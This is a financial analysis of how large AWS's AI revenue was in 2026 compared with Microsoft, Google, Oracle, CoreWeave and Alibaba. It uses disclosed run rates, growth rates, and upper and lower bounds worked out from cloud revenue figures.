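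Microsoft's AI business was therefore larger than AWS's in early 2026, even after subtracting any plausible amount for office assistants. It is uncertain whether Microsoft's was also larger among ordinary business customers, because neither company's AI figure separates them from the AI labs.

### After April 2026

Microsoft didn't update its AI run rate when it reported its April to June results in July, and it gave no reason on the earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). In the results announcement, Nadella instead highlighted Azure's first year above $100 billion and more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion*. At $30 a month each, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, 50% more than the previous quarter's calculation.

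In September, Microsoft reorganized its financial reporting into two segments, Agents and Infra and Devices and Consumer, and promised to publish Azure's revenue in dollars every quarter. Nadella said the aim was to give investors more transparency and match how the company runs its business, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting*. He listed Azure, Microsoft 365 and advertising among the businesses that would get their own revenue figures, but not AI. eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) noted that the new format still doesn't show how much of Azure's revenue comes from OpenAI.

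Microsoft's October 28 earnings release also gave no AI run rate among its highlights, and Nadella and Hood gave none in their prepared remarks. Nadella declined to say how many Copilot seats customers were paying for, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026).

The figure is more likely missing because AI revenue had become harder to separate from the rest than because it had stalled. GitHub Copilot's revenue jumped in the June quarter, when Microsoft began charging for usage, and Foundry's revenue more than tripled in the year to September. Microsoft now sells Copilot as part of E7, a bundle that also contains office and security software, so any AI total depends on how much of the bundle's price counts as AI revenue. Copilot customers can also pay for usage on top of their seats, which makes the seat calculation less useful for later quarters,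 even if Microsoft resumes publishing seat numbers.

Amazon's next AI figure, more than $25 billion for April to June 2026, has no Microsoft counterpart. Comparing it with Microsoft's $37 billion for January to March gives a ratio of about 1.5 to 1, which overstates how far AWS closed the gap because Microsoft's AI business kept growing after March. Growth of 123% a year is about 22% a quarter. At that pace, Microsoft's run rate would have reached about $45 billion in April to June, or 1.8 times AWS's.

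The growth in Microsoft's total cloud revenue puts a rough upper limit on its AI run rate. To stay at 2.5 times AWS's, that run rate would have needed to reach about $62 billion, which would have required $6.2 billion more AI revenue than in the previous quarter. Microsoft Cloud revenue grew by only $4.8 billion, from $54.5 billion to $59.3 billion. Even if AI accounted for all of that increase, Microsoft's AI run rate would have been about $56 billion, or a little over 2.2 times AWS's.

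AWS therefore probably narrowed Microsoft's lead between the two quarters, though by less than the mismatched figures suggest. This is uncertain mainly because, again, Amazon reports minimums rather than exact figures. If its first-quarter run rate was actually $18 billion, Microsoft's lead was already down to about 2 to 1 and may have barely changed by June.

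## Google's growth rates without a dollar figure

Alphabet announced the growth of Google's AI products in percentages, without dollar amounts. In February 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that revenue from products built on Google's own generative AI models had grown by nearly 400% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. That was much faster than in the previous quarter, according to Alphabet's transcript. On April 29, Pichai put the growth for January to March at nearly 800%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Amazon's $15 billion figure and Microsoft's $37 billion figure are for the same quarter.

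Pichai added in April that enterprise AI solutions had become Google Cloud's main growth driver for the first time. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, named AI solutions as the largest of four sources of growth. The others were AI infrastructure (TPUs and GPUs), core Google Cloud Platform (ordinary computing, data analytics and security) and Workspace (Google's office software).

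In his next remarks, on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) credited AI infrastructure and AI solutions with powering Cloud's 82% growth, but didn't say how fast revenue from either was growing. On the October call, he again named the two as Cloud's main drivers. A Chinese-language summary of that call, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), gives growth rates for Cloud revenue and for the use of Google's models, but none for AI revenue.

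This silence is weak evidence of a slowdown. Growth of 800% can't last long in any business, since two years of it would multiply revenue by 81. The percentage was bound to fall once Google was comparing against quarters in which it already sold a lot of AI, and a falling percentage looks unimpressive even when sales are rising quickly.

Ashkenazi came closest to giving a dollar amount in February, when she said that enterprise AI products "were generating billions in quarterly revenues". She was describing infrastructure and solutions together, so the remark covers more than the products that grew by nearly 400%. "Billions" implies at least $2 billion a quarter, or $8 billion a year, but AWS's $3.75 billion a quarter would also fit. Pichai also said that 14 of Google Cloud's product lines each brought in more than $1 billion a year, but he didn't say which were AI products.

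### What the growth rates cover

Pichai's wording, "products built on our gen AI models", suggests he means Google's own models. The ones Google offers to Cloud customers include Gemini, its main model family, as well as Imagen for images, Veo for video, Chirp for speech and Lyria for music. What a software company pays to use Gemini through Vertex AI almost certainly counts, and so does what a bank pays for seats in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant and agent platform for employees.

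Google's growth rate appears to exclude revenue from rented accelerators. A lab that trains its own model on TPUs isn't buying anything built on Google's models, and Ashkenazi listed AI infrastructure separately from AI solutions. The word "our" also seems to exclude other companies' models that Google Cloud hosts, such as Claude. Amazon's $15 billion very likely includes revenue from both rented accelerators and other companies' models.

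Alphabet didn't explain how it counts revenue from older products to which it has added Gemini. Workspace, which includes Gemini with email and documents, is probably outside the category, because Ashkenazi reported its growth separately. But Gemini also works inside Google's security tools and BigQuery, its data analysis service, where Gemini-powered workflows grew more than thirtyfold in a year. If Google began counting the whole price of such a product once it contained Gemini, the category would grow without any new sales.

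| What the customer buys | Google's growth figure | Amazon's AI run rate |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own models | Yes | Very likely |
| Another company's model | Apparently not | Very likely, perhaps only the fee |
| Rented accelerators | Apparently not | Very likely |
| AI assistants and agents for employees | Very likely | Probably |
| Office software with AI built in | Probably not | No large equivalent |

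Although Google's category is narrower, it can include more revenue from the same customer spending. Google owns Gemini, so it records the full price, whereas AWS may record only its fee when it sells Anthropic's Claude.

The category probably also leaves out what Google earns from AI outside its cloud business. Pichai gave both percentages while discussing Google Cloud, but consumer subscriptions to the Gemini app and advertising belong to another segment, Google Services. AI's contribution to advertising is now hard to separate from the rest. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in April that more than 30% of customers' spending on search ads went through AI-enabled campaigns. That share of the quarter's $60.4 billion in search revenue would be about $18 billion, nearly five times what AWS earned from AI. Most of those advertisers would have bought search ads anyway,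 so few people would call all of it AI revenue.

### Why 800% growth doesn't reveal the size

Revenue that grows by 800% reaches nine times its starting level. The growth Pichai announced could mean that quarterly revenue from Google's products rose from $100 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $900 million a year later, a run rate of $3.6 billion. It could also mean that quarterly revenue rose from $400 million to $3.6 billion, a run rate of $14.4 billion.

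To match AWS's $15 billion, Google would have needed a starting level of about $417 million, or 3.4% of Google Cloud's revenue in early 2025. That share is not obviously too high or too low for products that were still fairly new.

Google's products would have needed a run rate of $2.5 billion at the start of the year to add about $20 billion to it by the end, the amount Microsoft's AI business added.

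### Upper limits

Google Cloud's total revenue limits how large these products could have been. It grew by 63% to $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it was about $12.3 billion a year earlier, and the increase was $7.7 billion. Products that grew by 800% added eight times their starting revenue. If all of that revenue was in Google Cloud, and the rest of Google Cloud did not shrink:

8 × starting revenue ≤ $7.7 billion

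starting revenue ≤ about $0.96 billion

Nine times $0.96 billion is about $8.7 billion a quarter, which gives a run rate of at most $35 billion. The reported growth was "nearly" 800%, but at 780% the limit would still be about $35 billion.

The assumption that all the revenue was in Google Cloud matters more. If the category also included consumer subscriptions, part of the growth would appear in the segment line that contains them, which rose by about $2 billion over the year. The limit would then be about $44 billion.

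The true figure is probably far below $35 billion, because that result requires the rest of Google Cloud not to have grown at all. Ashkenazi said that AI infrastructure had grown strongly, that core Google Cloud Platform was a sizable contributor and that Workspace had grown at a strong double-digit rate. Google also completed its purchase of the security company Wiz in March, which added some revenue that had nothing to do with Gemini. The result is sensitive to how fast all this grew:

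| Growth in the rest of Google Cloud | Run rate of products built on Google's models |
|---|---|
| 0% | About $35 billion |
| 20% | About $24 billion |
| 30% | About $19 billion |
| 40% | About $13 billion |

The run rate equals AWS's $15 billion if the rest of Google Cloud grew by about 37%. That is possible because the rest includes rented accelerators, which were in very strong demand.

The growth rate for the previous quarter gives a tighter limit. Revenue was about five times its year-earlier level in the fourth quarter of 2025 and about nine times in the first quarter of 2026. If these products earned at least as much in early 2025 as in late 2024, their revenue must have grown by at least 80% between those two most recent quarters, because nine is 80% more than five.

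But Google Cloud's total revenue rose by $2.3 billion, from $17.7 billion in the fourth quarter to $20 billion in the first. If the rest of the business did not shrink, the products' 80% growth means they earned at most $2.9 billion in the fourth quarter and $5.2 billion in the first, which is an annual run rate of about $21 billion. They therefore added at most about $18 billion over the year, less than Microsoft's AI business did.

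This second limit rests on more assumptions than the first. The rest of Google Cloud could have shrunk slightly, since the first quarter is two days shorter than the fourth and many customers pay for what they use. If its revenue fell by $300 million, the limit would rise to about $23 billion. The limit would fall to about $17 billion if these products' revenue grew by 25% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

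Comparing the two growth rates also assumes that Google used the same definition in both quarters, and there is some reason to doubt that. An 80% rise in revenue is faster than the 60% growth in the tokens that customers processed through direct use of Google's models, or the 40% growth in Gemini Enterprise's paid monthly users. This could be because customers moved to more expensive models, such as Gemini 3, or because Google added products to the category. If Google added products and recalculated the earlier year to match, 800% would be a fair growth rate for the new category, but comparing it with the previous quarter's 400% would be meaningless. The $35 billion limit would still hold.

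### A lower limit

Ashkenazi named AI solutions as the largest of four contributors to Google Cloud's growth, which also makes a very small figure unlikely. The largest of four contributions to a $7.7 billion increase must be at least a quarter of the total, so AI solutions added at least $1.9 billion to quarterly revenue. They probably added more, since the four contributions are unlikely to have been equal.

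Answering an analyst on the same call, Pichai said that enterprise AI solutions had grown by 800%. If he and Ashkenazi meant the same products, growth accounted for eight ninths of the quarter's revenue from those products. That revenue would then total at least $2.2 billion, an annual run rate of nearly $9 billion.

They may not have meant exactly the same products. Ashkenazi said that demand for leading models "including Gemini 3" drove AI solutions, which could include models from other companies. If so, the products built on Google's own models could have earned less than $2.2 billion. But whatever their growth rate, AI solutions as a whole must still have brought in at least the $1.9 billion they added, a run rate of about $7.7 billion.

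### Google's rank against AWS

Together, these limits put the run rate of products built on Google's models between about $9 billion and $21 billion in early 2026. AWS's $15 billion is in the middle of that range, so the growth rates don't show which was larger. Google's products were very probably smaller than Microsoft's whole AI business, since even the loosest limit for revenue within Google Cloud is below $37 billion.

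A fairer comparison with AWS would add Google's revenue from renting out accelerators and hosting other companies' models. If AI solutions brought in only $1.9 billion in the quarter, Google would have needed about $1.8 billion from these sources, or about 9% of Google Cloud's revenue, to match AWS's $3.75 billion. Pichai said in February that Google's accelerators served leading AI labs, governments and companies such as Citadel Securities and Mercedes-Benz, so $1.8 billion a quarter seems plausible.

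Google Cloud's AI revenue, counted as broadly as Amazon appears to count its own, may therefore have been as large as AWS's or larger. This is far from certain, because Alphabet didn't publish its revenue from renting accelerators. If AWS's true run rate was $18 billion rather than the announced minimum of $15 billion, Google would have needed about $2.6 billion a quarter from those other sources to match it.

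Each company's revenue also depended on how much computing capacity it chose to sell. Pichai said in April that Cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. When an analyst asked how he divided scarce capacity, he said he started with what Google needed to develop its own leading models, then planned for Search, YouTube and Cloud. A chip earns no Cloud revenue while it trains the next version of Gemini. Amazon was also short of capacity, but AWS could earn revenue from a similar chip by renting it to Anthropic for model training.

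The same calculation isn't possible for the second quarter, when AWS's AI run rate passed $25 billion, because Pichai gave no growth rate to base it on in his July remarks. Google Cloud's total revenue also became a less reliable measure of its hosting and rental business during 2026, as Google began selling TPUs for customers to install in their own data centers.

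## What Oracle, CoreWeave and Alibaba report

Oracle, CoreWeave and Alibaba run smaller clouds than Google, but their AI businesses are easier to measure. CoreWeave sells little except AI computing, so its total revenue is close to its AI revenue. Alibaba reports its AI revenue. Oracle's reported cloud infrastructure revenue combines AI with ordinary computing, but the growth of the AI part is known for one quarter.

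### CoreWeave's total revenue

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia GPUs, mostly to AI labs and large technology companies. Its revenue from January to March 2026 was $2.08 billion, up from $982 million a year earlier, according to its *Record First Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026). That quarter's revenue multiplied by four gives a run rate of $8.3 billion, or 55% of the $15 billion that Amazon announced for AWS's AI business, although AWS's total revenue in the quarter was about 18 times CoreWeave's.

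The $2.08 billion comes from an income statement that follows accounting rules, so CoreWeave can't raise it by relabeling products as AI. A little of it may not be AI revenue, because CoreWeave's customers include the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, which could also use GPUs for other calculations.

CoreWeave's total also includes services that Amazon probably leaves out of its AI figure, such as storage for a lab's training data. But CoreWeave has no large equivalent of Bedrock or of assistants such as Quick. During the quarter it introduced Dedicated Inference, which lets customers run models on GPUs and supporting software they choose. Using it is closer to renting hardware than to paying by the token for Claude.

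AWS's lead in rented accelerators alone may therefore be small. Amazon hasn't published a breakdown of its AI revenue, but if model hosting and applications made up a third of it, the rest would be $10 billion a year, only about 20% more than CoreWeave's total.

CoreWeave reported a net loss of $740 million for the quarter, after $536 million in interest, and spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment, nearly four times its revenue. It depends heavily on loans, while Amazon can pay for much of its AI hardware with profits from its other businesses.

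### Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue

Oracle built its business on database software and now also rents out computing, including GPUs. Its fiscal year runs from June 1 to May 31, so its quarters don't match those of the other companies. Its third quarter of fiscal 2026 began and ended a month before Amazon's first quarter.

The revenue figures in this table come from Oracle's third-quarter and fourth-quarter earnings releases and from Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

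| Months | Oracle's name | Cloud infrastructure revenue | Growth over the year | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Third quarter of fiscal 2026 | $4.9 billion | 84% | $19.6 billion |
| March to May 2026 | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 | $5.8 billion | 93% | $23.2 billion |
| June to August 2026 | First quarter of fiscal 2027 | $7.4 billion | 121% | $29.6 billion |

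January and February fall in the first of these quarters and March in the second. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue for January to March was therefore about $5.2 billion (two thirds of $4.9 billion plus one third of $5.8 billion), an annual run rate of about $21 billion.

Oracle's figure is higher than AWS's $15 billion AI run rate, but it also includes ordinary computing, storage and cloud databases. The comparable AWS figure is its total run rate of $150 billion.

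Oracle's AI infrastructure revenue more than tripled in the year to the December to February quarter, according to CIO Dive. An upper limit on its size follows from this growth rate, by the same method as for Google. Growth of 84% to $4.9 billion means that cloud infrastructure revenue rose by about $2.2 billion. When revenue triples, two thirds of the new amount is growth. If all the AI revenue was in cloud infrastructure, and the rest of that business did not shrink:

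2/3 × AI revenue ≤ $2.2 billion

AI revenue ≤ about $3.4 billion

This gives a run rate of at most $13.4 billion. If AI revenue was still at least tripling in March to May, the upper limit was $16.8 billion for those months and about $14.5 billion for January to March, which is still slightly below AWS's announced minimum.

The actual figure was probably well below the limit, because the rest of Oracle's infrastructure business was growing too. Oracle's cloud database revenue rose by 35% in the December to February quarter. If everything other than AI grew at that pace, the AI run rate was about $9.5 billion. It could have been lower, but for it to be only $5 billion, the rest of the business would have had to grow by about 60%.

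Oracle's AI infrastructure revenue excludes the AI in its business applications, which the company reports separately, whereas Amazon's figure probably includes applications. Oracle's cloud applications brought in $4.0 billion from December to February, or $16 billion a year at that rate. Its AI infrastructure run rate is $10 billion, so Oracle would have to count nearly a third of its applications revenue as AI to match AWS's $15 billion.

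### Alibaba's AI-related products

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, also runs a large cloud business and develops its own AI models, called Qwen. Its disclosure is the most similar to Amazon's because it gives a run rate for AI revenue within the cloud business. Its fiscal year ends on March 31, so its quarters match calendar quarters.

For January to March 2026, Alibaba put annualized revenue from AI-related products at more than 35.8 billion yuan, or about $5.2 billion at 6.9 yuan to the dollar. That is about 35% of AWS's AI run rate. Alibaba's revenue from these products at least doubled from a year earlier for the eleventh quarter in a row.

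AI accounted for 30% of Alibaba's cloud revenue from external customers, three times AI's share at AWS. Both percentages exclude sales to the parent company's other businesses. Alibaba's AI revenue and the 30% share imply external cloud revenue of about 30 billion yuan for the quarter. The cloud business reported 41.6 billion yuan in total, so more than a quarter of its revenue came from other parts of Alibaba.

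One reason for the higher share could be that Alibaba, like Google, records the full price when customers use its own models. "AI-related" is also a loose label, so Alibaba could be counting some storage or ordinary computing that customers buy for AI work.

*连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports that Alibaba's AI revenue reached 17.9 billion yuan in the July to September quarter, double the figure two quarters earlier. That is about $2.7 billion, or an annual run rate of $10.7 billion, at the exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar implied by Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026).

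Some of that increase may come from a change in what Alibaba counts. In the June quarter, Alibaba merged its cloud business with T-Head, its chip unit, into a segment called AI Cloud and Compute Services. It now distinguishes recurring cloud revenue from sales of computing equipment. If the AI figure now includes equipment sales that Alibaba excluded in March, the two amounts aren't fully comparable.

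Equipment doesn't seem to explain the segment's growth over the full year, though. Recurring revenue from external customers rose 67% in the September quarter, slightly more than the 64% rise in total external revenue.

### Double counting between clouds

Some AI spending appears in the revenue of two clouds. If a lab pays Microsoft $100 for computing, and Microsoft rents the GPUs from CoreWeave for $80, Microsoft records $100 in revenue and CoreWeave records $80. Both figures are correct, but adding them gives $180 of cloud revenue from a customer who spent $100.

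This overlap could be large, because Microsoft provided about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Parameter. If that share held in January to March 2026, Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $1.4 billion in the quarter. Microsoft's AI revenue, AWS's AI revenue and CoreWeave's total revenue add up to $15.1 billion for that quarter, so as much as 9% of the sum may be double counted. Removing the overlap would raise AWS's share of the total from 25% to 27%.

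The real overlap was probably smaller. Microsoft may use some of CoreWeave's GPUs for its own research, which brings in no revenue from customers. Its share of CoreWeave's business was also likely to fall as contracts with other customers began. *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders* reports that no customer made up more than 35% of CoreWeave's backlog, down from 85% at the start of 2025. If Microsoft's share of revenue had already dropped to 35% by early 2026, it paid CoreWeave about $0.7 billion for the quarter.

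CoreWeave's newer customers create less double counting. Meta, which committed another $21 billion to CoreWeave in March 2026, earns its money mainly from advertising, so its payments don't reappear in another cloud's revenue. When OpenAI rents from CoreWeave directly instead of through Microsoft, only CoreWeave records the sale. Anthropic rents different machines from AWS and CoreWeave, so adding its payments to the two companies doesn't double count any revenue.

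Double counting doesn't reduce Microsoft's lead over AWS in sales to customers, since Microsoft did make those sales. It matters more when comparing who supplies the hardware. Subtracting $1.4 billion a quarter from Microsoft's AI revenue would lower its run rate from $37 billion to about $31.5 billion, still about twice AWS's.

Oracle's revenue overlaps with its competitors' in a different way, because it sells databases that run inside their clouds. Revenue from these databases in the December to February quarter was up 531% from a year earlier. If a host cloud charges Oracle for space and power, the host also counts part of the customer's payment as revenue. Much of this is ordinary database work, so the overlap affects comparisons of total cloud revenue more than comparisons of AI revenue.

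### AWS's rank

In early 2026, AWS's AI revenue was well below Microsoft's but above that of Oracle, CoreWeave or Alibaba. It exceeded CoreWeave's total revenue and Alibaba's AI revenue combined. Oracle was probably the closest to AWS.

| Company | What the figure covers | Run rate for January to March 2026 | Latest run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI revenue | Over $37 billion | No later figure |
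| AWS | AI revenue | Over $15 billion | Over $25 billion (April to June) |
| Oracle | AI infrastructure, calculated limit | At most about $14.5 billion | At most about $23 billion (June to August) |
| CoreWeave | All revenue | $8.3 billion | $14.6 billion (July to September) |
| Alibaba | AI-related products | Over $5.2 billion | $10.7 billion (July to September) |

Oracle's later limit is the earlier limit of $3.4 billion plus the whole $2.5 billion increase in its cloud infrastructure revenue since the December to February quarter. AWS was therefore still ahead, even though Oracle's quarter ended two months later than the one used for AWS's $25 billion figure. But Oracle was expanding quickly. It added 850 megawatts of data center capacity from June to August (Oracle, 2026), while CoreWeave's entire active capacity had just passed 1,000 megawatts in the first quarter.

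CoreWeave's revenue rose to $2.58 billion in April to June, a run rate of $10.3 billion (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). That was about 41% of AWS's AI run rate, down from 55% a quarter earlier. CoreWeave's capacity was sold out, so it could grow only as fast as it brought new data centers into use.

CoreWeave grew faster over the summer, with revenue of $3.66 billion in July to September. That made its run rate almost as high as AWS's AI run rate two quarters earlier. The company expected 2026 revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Subtracting the first three quarters leaves $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion for the fourth, a run rate of roughly $19 billion to $20 billion. It is unclear whether CoreWeave was gaining on AWS by then, because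 the latest dollar figure for AWS's AI revenue is from the June quarter.

CoreWeave's growth also depends on its lenders. The company planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. In November it ruled out new unsecured debt for now, and one analyst called the company "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

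## What reported cloud revenue shows

Each company decides what to count as AI revenue, but the revenue of a whole cloud business follows accounting rules. If AI brings in a lot of new business, total revenue should grow faster. During 2026, growth sped up at all three of the largest clouds, though AWS grew the slowest in percentage terms.

| Calendar quarter of 2026 | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
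|---|---|---|---|
| First | $37.6 billion (+28%) | $26.0 billion (+40%) | $20.0 billion (+63%) |
| Second | $42.2 billion (+37%) | $29.4 billion (+42%) | $24.8 billion (+82%) |
| Third | $46.0 billion (+39%) | $33.2 billion (+48%) | $30.7 billion (+103%) |
| Operating margin, third quarter | 38.7% | Not disclosed | 36.2% |

The percentages in brackets compare each quarter with the same quarter of 2025. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Azure's revenue for the first two quarters comes from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), and for the third from *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). Google Cloud's second-quarter revenue comes from *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud* (Moyo, 2026), and its third-quarter revenue and margin from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue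 doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

### Azure's revenue in dollars

Before September 2026, outsiders had to estimate Azure's quarterly revenue. Microsoft gave only Azure's growth rate each quarter and added a yearly dollar total in 2025, according to 财联社's *微软十余年来首次大改财报结构* (2026). Amazon has published AWS's revenue since 2015, and Alphabet has published Google Cloud's since 2020.

When Microsoft announced its new segments in a September 2 filing, it also disclosed Azure's revenue for each of the previous eight quarters. On October 28, it included a dollar figure for Azure in its quarterly results for the first time. Based on these figures, Azure's revenue was 72% of AWS's in the third quarter of 2026, up from 68% a year earlier.

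Microsoft narrowed the definition of Azure at the same time. It moved GitHub's cloud services, other developer tools and Security Copilot to Microsoft 365, and healthcare products to a new category called Industry solutions. The change lowered Azure's revenue for the year to June 2025 by roughly 3%, from about $75 billion to a restated $72.6 billion, and its growth for April to June 2026 from 43% to 42%. Azure now consists mostly of computing, storage and AI services that customers pay for as they use them, which makes it more similar to AWS than before.

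### Differences in scope

Microsoft also publishes a larger total, Microsoft Cloud, which reached $63.9 billion in the third quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1* release. That is 39% more than AWS's revenue, but Azure accounted for only a little over half of the Microsoft total. The rest came from business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which include Office, and from products such as Dynamics (software for sales and accounting) and LinkedIn's recruiting tools. AWS has no comparable range of office software, so Azure is a better comparison for AWS than Microsoft Cloud.

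Alphabet reports Workspace revenue as part of Google Cloud's total, which makes Google Cloud look larger beside AWS than a figure for computing and AI alone would. It probably also makes Google Cloud's growth look slower, because Workspace is an older business that was unlikely to be growing as fast as the rest.

Google's new TPU sales raise growth because most or all of a chip's price can count as revenue in a single quarter. Some of the jump to $30.7 billion could therefore come from hardware sales that Google would have to repeat every quarter to keep its revenue at that level.

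### Growth in dollars

The same revenue increase is a higher percentage for a smaller cloud, so this table shows each cloud's increase in dollars from the same quarter of 2025. The amounts for AWS and Google Cloud are calculated from rounded growth rates and could be off by about $0.1 billion.

| Calendar quarter of 2026 | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8.2 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
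| Second | $11.3 billion | $8.7 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Third | $13.0 billion | $10.8 billion | $15.6 billion |

AWS added more revenue than Azure in every quarter, despite its lower growth rate. Its lead over Azure widened from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $12.8 billion a year later.

Google Cloud did better against AWS. It added about as much revenue as AWS in the second quarter and $2.6 billion more than AWS in the third, even though it was less than half AWS's size a year earlier. AWS's lead over Google Cloud shrank from about $17.9 billion to $15.3 billion.

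AWS's share of the three clouds' combined revenue fell from about 47% in the third quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third quarter of 2026. Azure's share fell from 32% to 30%, while Google Cloud's rose from 21% to 28%. The combined revenue excludes Oracle, Alibaba, CoreWeave and many smaller cloud companies, and it includes Google's Workspace revenue, which raises Google's share.

### AI's part in AWS's growth

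Taken at face value, Amazon's AI run rates of over $15 billion in the first quarter and over $25 billion in the second imply that AI accounted for 54% of the $4.6 billion increase in AWS's quarterly revenue.

That share is rough because Amazon gave both run rates as minimums. If the true figures were $18 billion and $25 billion, AI would have added $1.75 billion, or 38% of the increase. If they were $15 billion and $28 billion, it would have added $3.25 billion, or 71%.

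Amazon reported that AI revenue grew by a triple-digit percentage in the year to the second quarter, which means it at least doubled. If AI revenue was $6.25 billion in that quarter, it was no more than about $3.1 billion a year earlier, so AI added at least $3.1 billion to AWS's quarterly revenue over the year.

The upper limit assumes the lowest possible starting level. In April 2025, Jassy described the AI run rate as "multi-billion-dollar", so it was at least $2 billion, or $0.5 billion a quarter. Growth from that level to $6.25 billion a quarter would have added $5.75 billion.

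AWS's total quarterly revenue rose by $11.3 billion over that year, so AI accounted for between 28% and 51% of the growth. Both percentages would be a little higher if the true run rate were well above $25 billion.

The same figures imply that the rest of AWS grew by 18% to 30%. Even 18% is substantial for a business already taking in around $30 billion a quarter. Some of that growth may also have come from AI customers buying other AWS services.

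### Why AWS grew more slowly

Jassy wrote in Amazon's April shareholder letter that "AWS could be growing even faster", and he blamed a shortage of capacity. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expected to double its total by the end of 2027, but it still could not serve all its customers. Two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, and Amazon had to refuse.

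The shortage continued through the year. In July, Jassy said Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and expected the same in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. In late October, Bishop's *Amazon earnings preview* (2026) reported that customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of 2027.

On the October results call, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the new capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That rate is about 2.25 million chips a year. In April, Amazon (2026) had reported receiving more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous twelve months. If the two figures are comparable, the number of chips arriving each year had barely increased, and most of the growth in computing power had to come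 from newer, more powerful chips.

Another possible explanation for AWS's slower growth is that it trails its rivals in AI. AI made up about 10% of AWS's revenue in early 2026, compared with about 21% of revenue in the Microsoft segment that contained Azure, even excluding Copilot for office workers. If AI revenue doubled at both companies, it would add about 10 percentage points to AWS's growth and 21 to the Microsoft segment's. AWS could therefore match Microsoft's AI growth rate and still grow more slowly overall.

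AWS's larger size doesn't explain the gap by itself. In the last quarter of 2025, AWS had revenue of about $35.5 billion and was growing by 24%. Azure had almost reached that size by the third quarter of 2026 and was growing twice as fast. The comparison favors Azure somewhat, because demand for AI was stronger in late 2026 than a year earlier. Still, Azure's growth shows that a cloud business with more than $30 billion in quarterly revenue can grow by nearly half in a year.

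Limited capacity doesn't fully explain it either, since Microsoft and Google were also short of capacity and still grew faster than AWS. Microsoft's Hood said in October that demand exceeded supply and that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*. Google had reported unmet demand in April.

Microsoft managed this partly by getting more out of machines it already had. Hood said engineers had made the company's GPUs more efficient, which freed capacity for Foundry customers, and had found underused CPUs that Microsoft could rent out. Higher revenue per token also helped. Hood expected Azure to grow 49% to 50% in the fourth quarter, excluding currency effects, even though some leased GPUs would not arrive until 2027.

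A shortage at AWS could still explain its slower growth if it was worse than the shortages elsewhere, but the companies report capacity differently. Amazon gives gigawatts of power, while Microsoft's Nadella said his company added 31 data centers in April to June and 24 in July to September. Data centers vary too much in size to convert one measure into the other.

Oracle added 850 megawatts of capacity in June to August 2026, close to AWS's 2025 average of about 975 megawatts a quarter, although Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue was less than a fifth of AWS's. The comparison is rough because AWS was probably building faster by mid-2026 than in 2025, but some competitors were still adding much more capacity relative to their size.

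Both explanations are probably partly right. AWS entered 2026 with less AI revenue for its size than Microsoft, and a shortage of capacity limited how quickly it could catch up. AWS's growth rate trailed Azure's by 15 percentage points in the fourth quarter of 2025 and by 9 points in the third quarter of 2026. Its gap with Google Cloud, however, widened from 35 points to 64 over the first three quarters of 2026.

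Amazon expects AWS's growth to keep accelerating. In the company's third-quarter results, Jassy projected growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would nearly double AWS's revenue. The projection depends on new data centers opening on time.

### Operating margins

AI has not visibly hurt AWS's profitability so far. Its operating income was $14.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (a 37.8% operating margin), $16.6 billion in the second (39.3%) and $17.8 billion in the third (38.7%). The margin was about 35% in the third quarter of 2025. AI earns less per dollar of sales than AWS's older services, but profits from the rest of the business, or savings elsewhere, have more than made up the difference.

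Google Cloud's margin improved much more, from about 24% in the third quarter of 2025 to 36% a year later, which is close to AWS's margin. Its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion over the same period, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That $7.5 billion increase was also larger than AWS's increase of $6.4 billion. Google's growth therefore doesn't seem to have come from selling computing at a loss.

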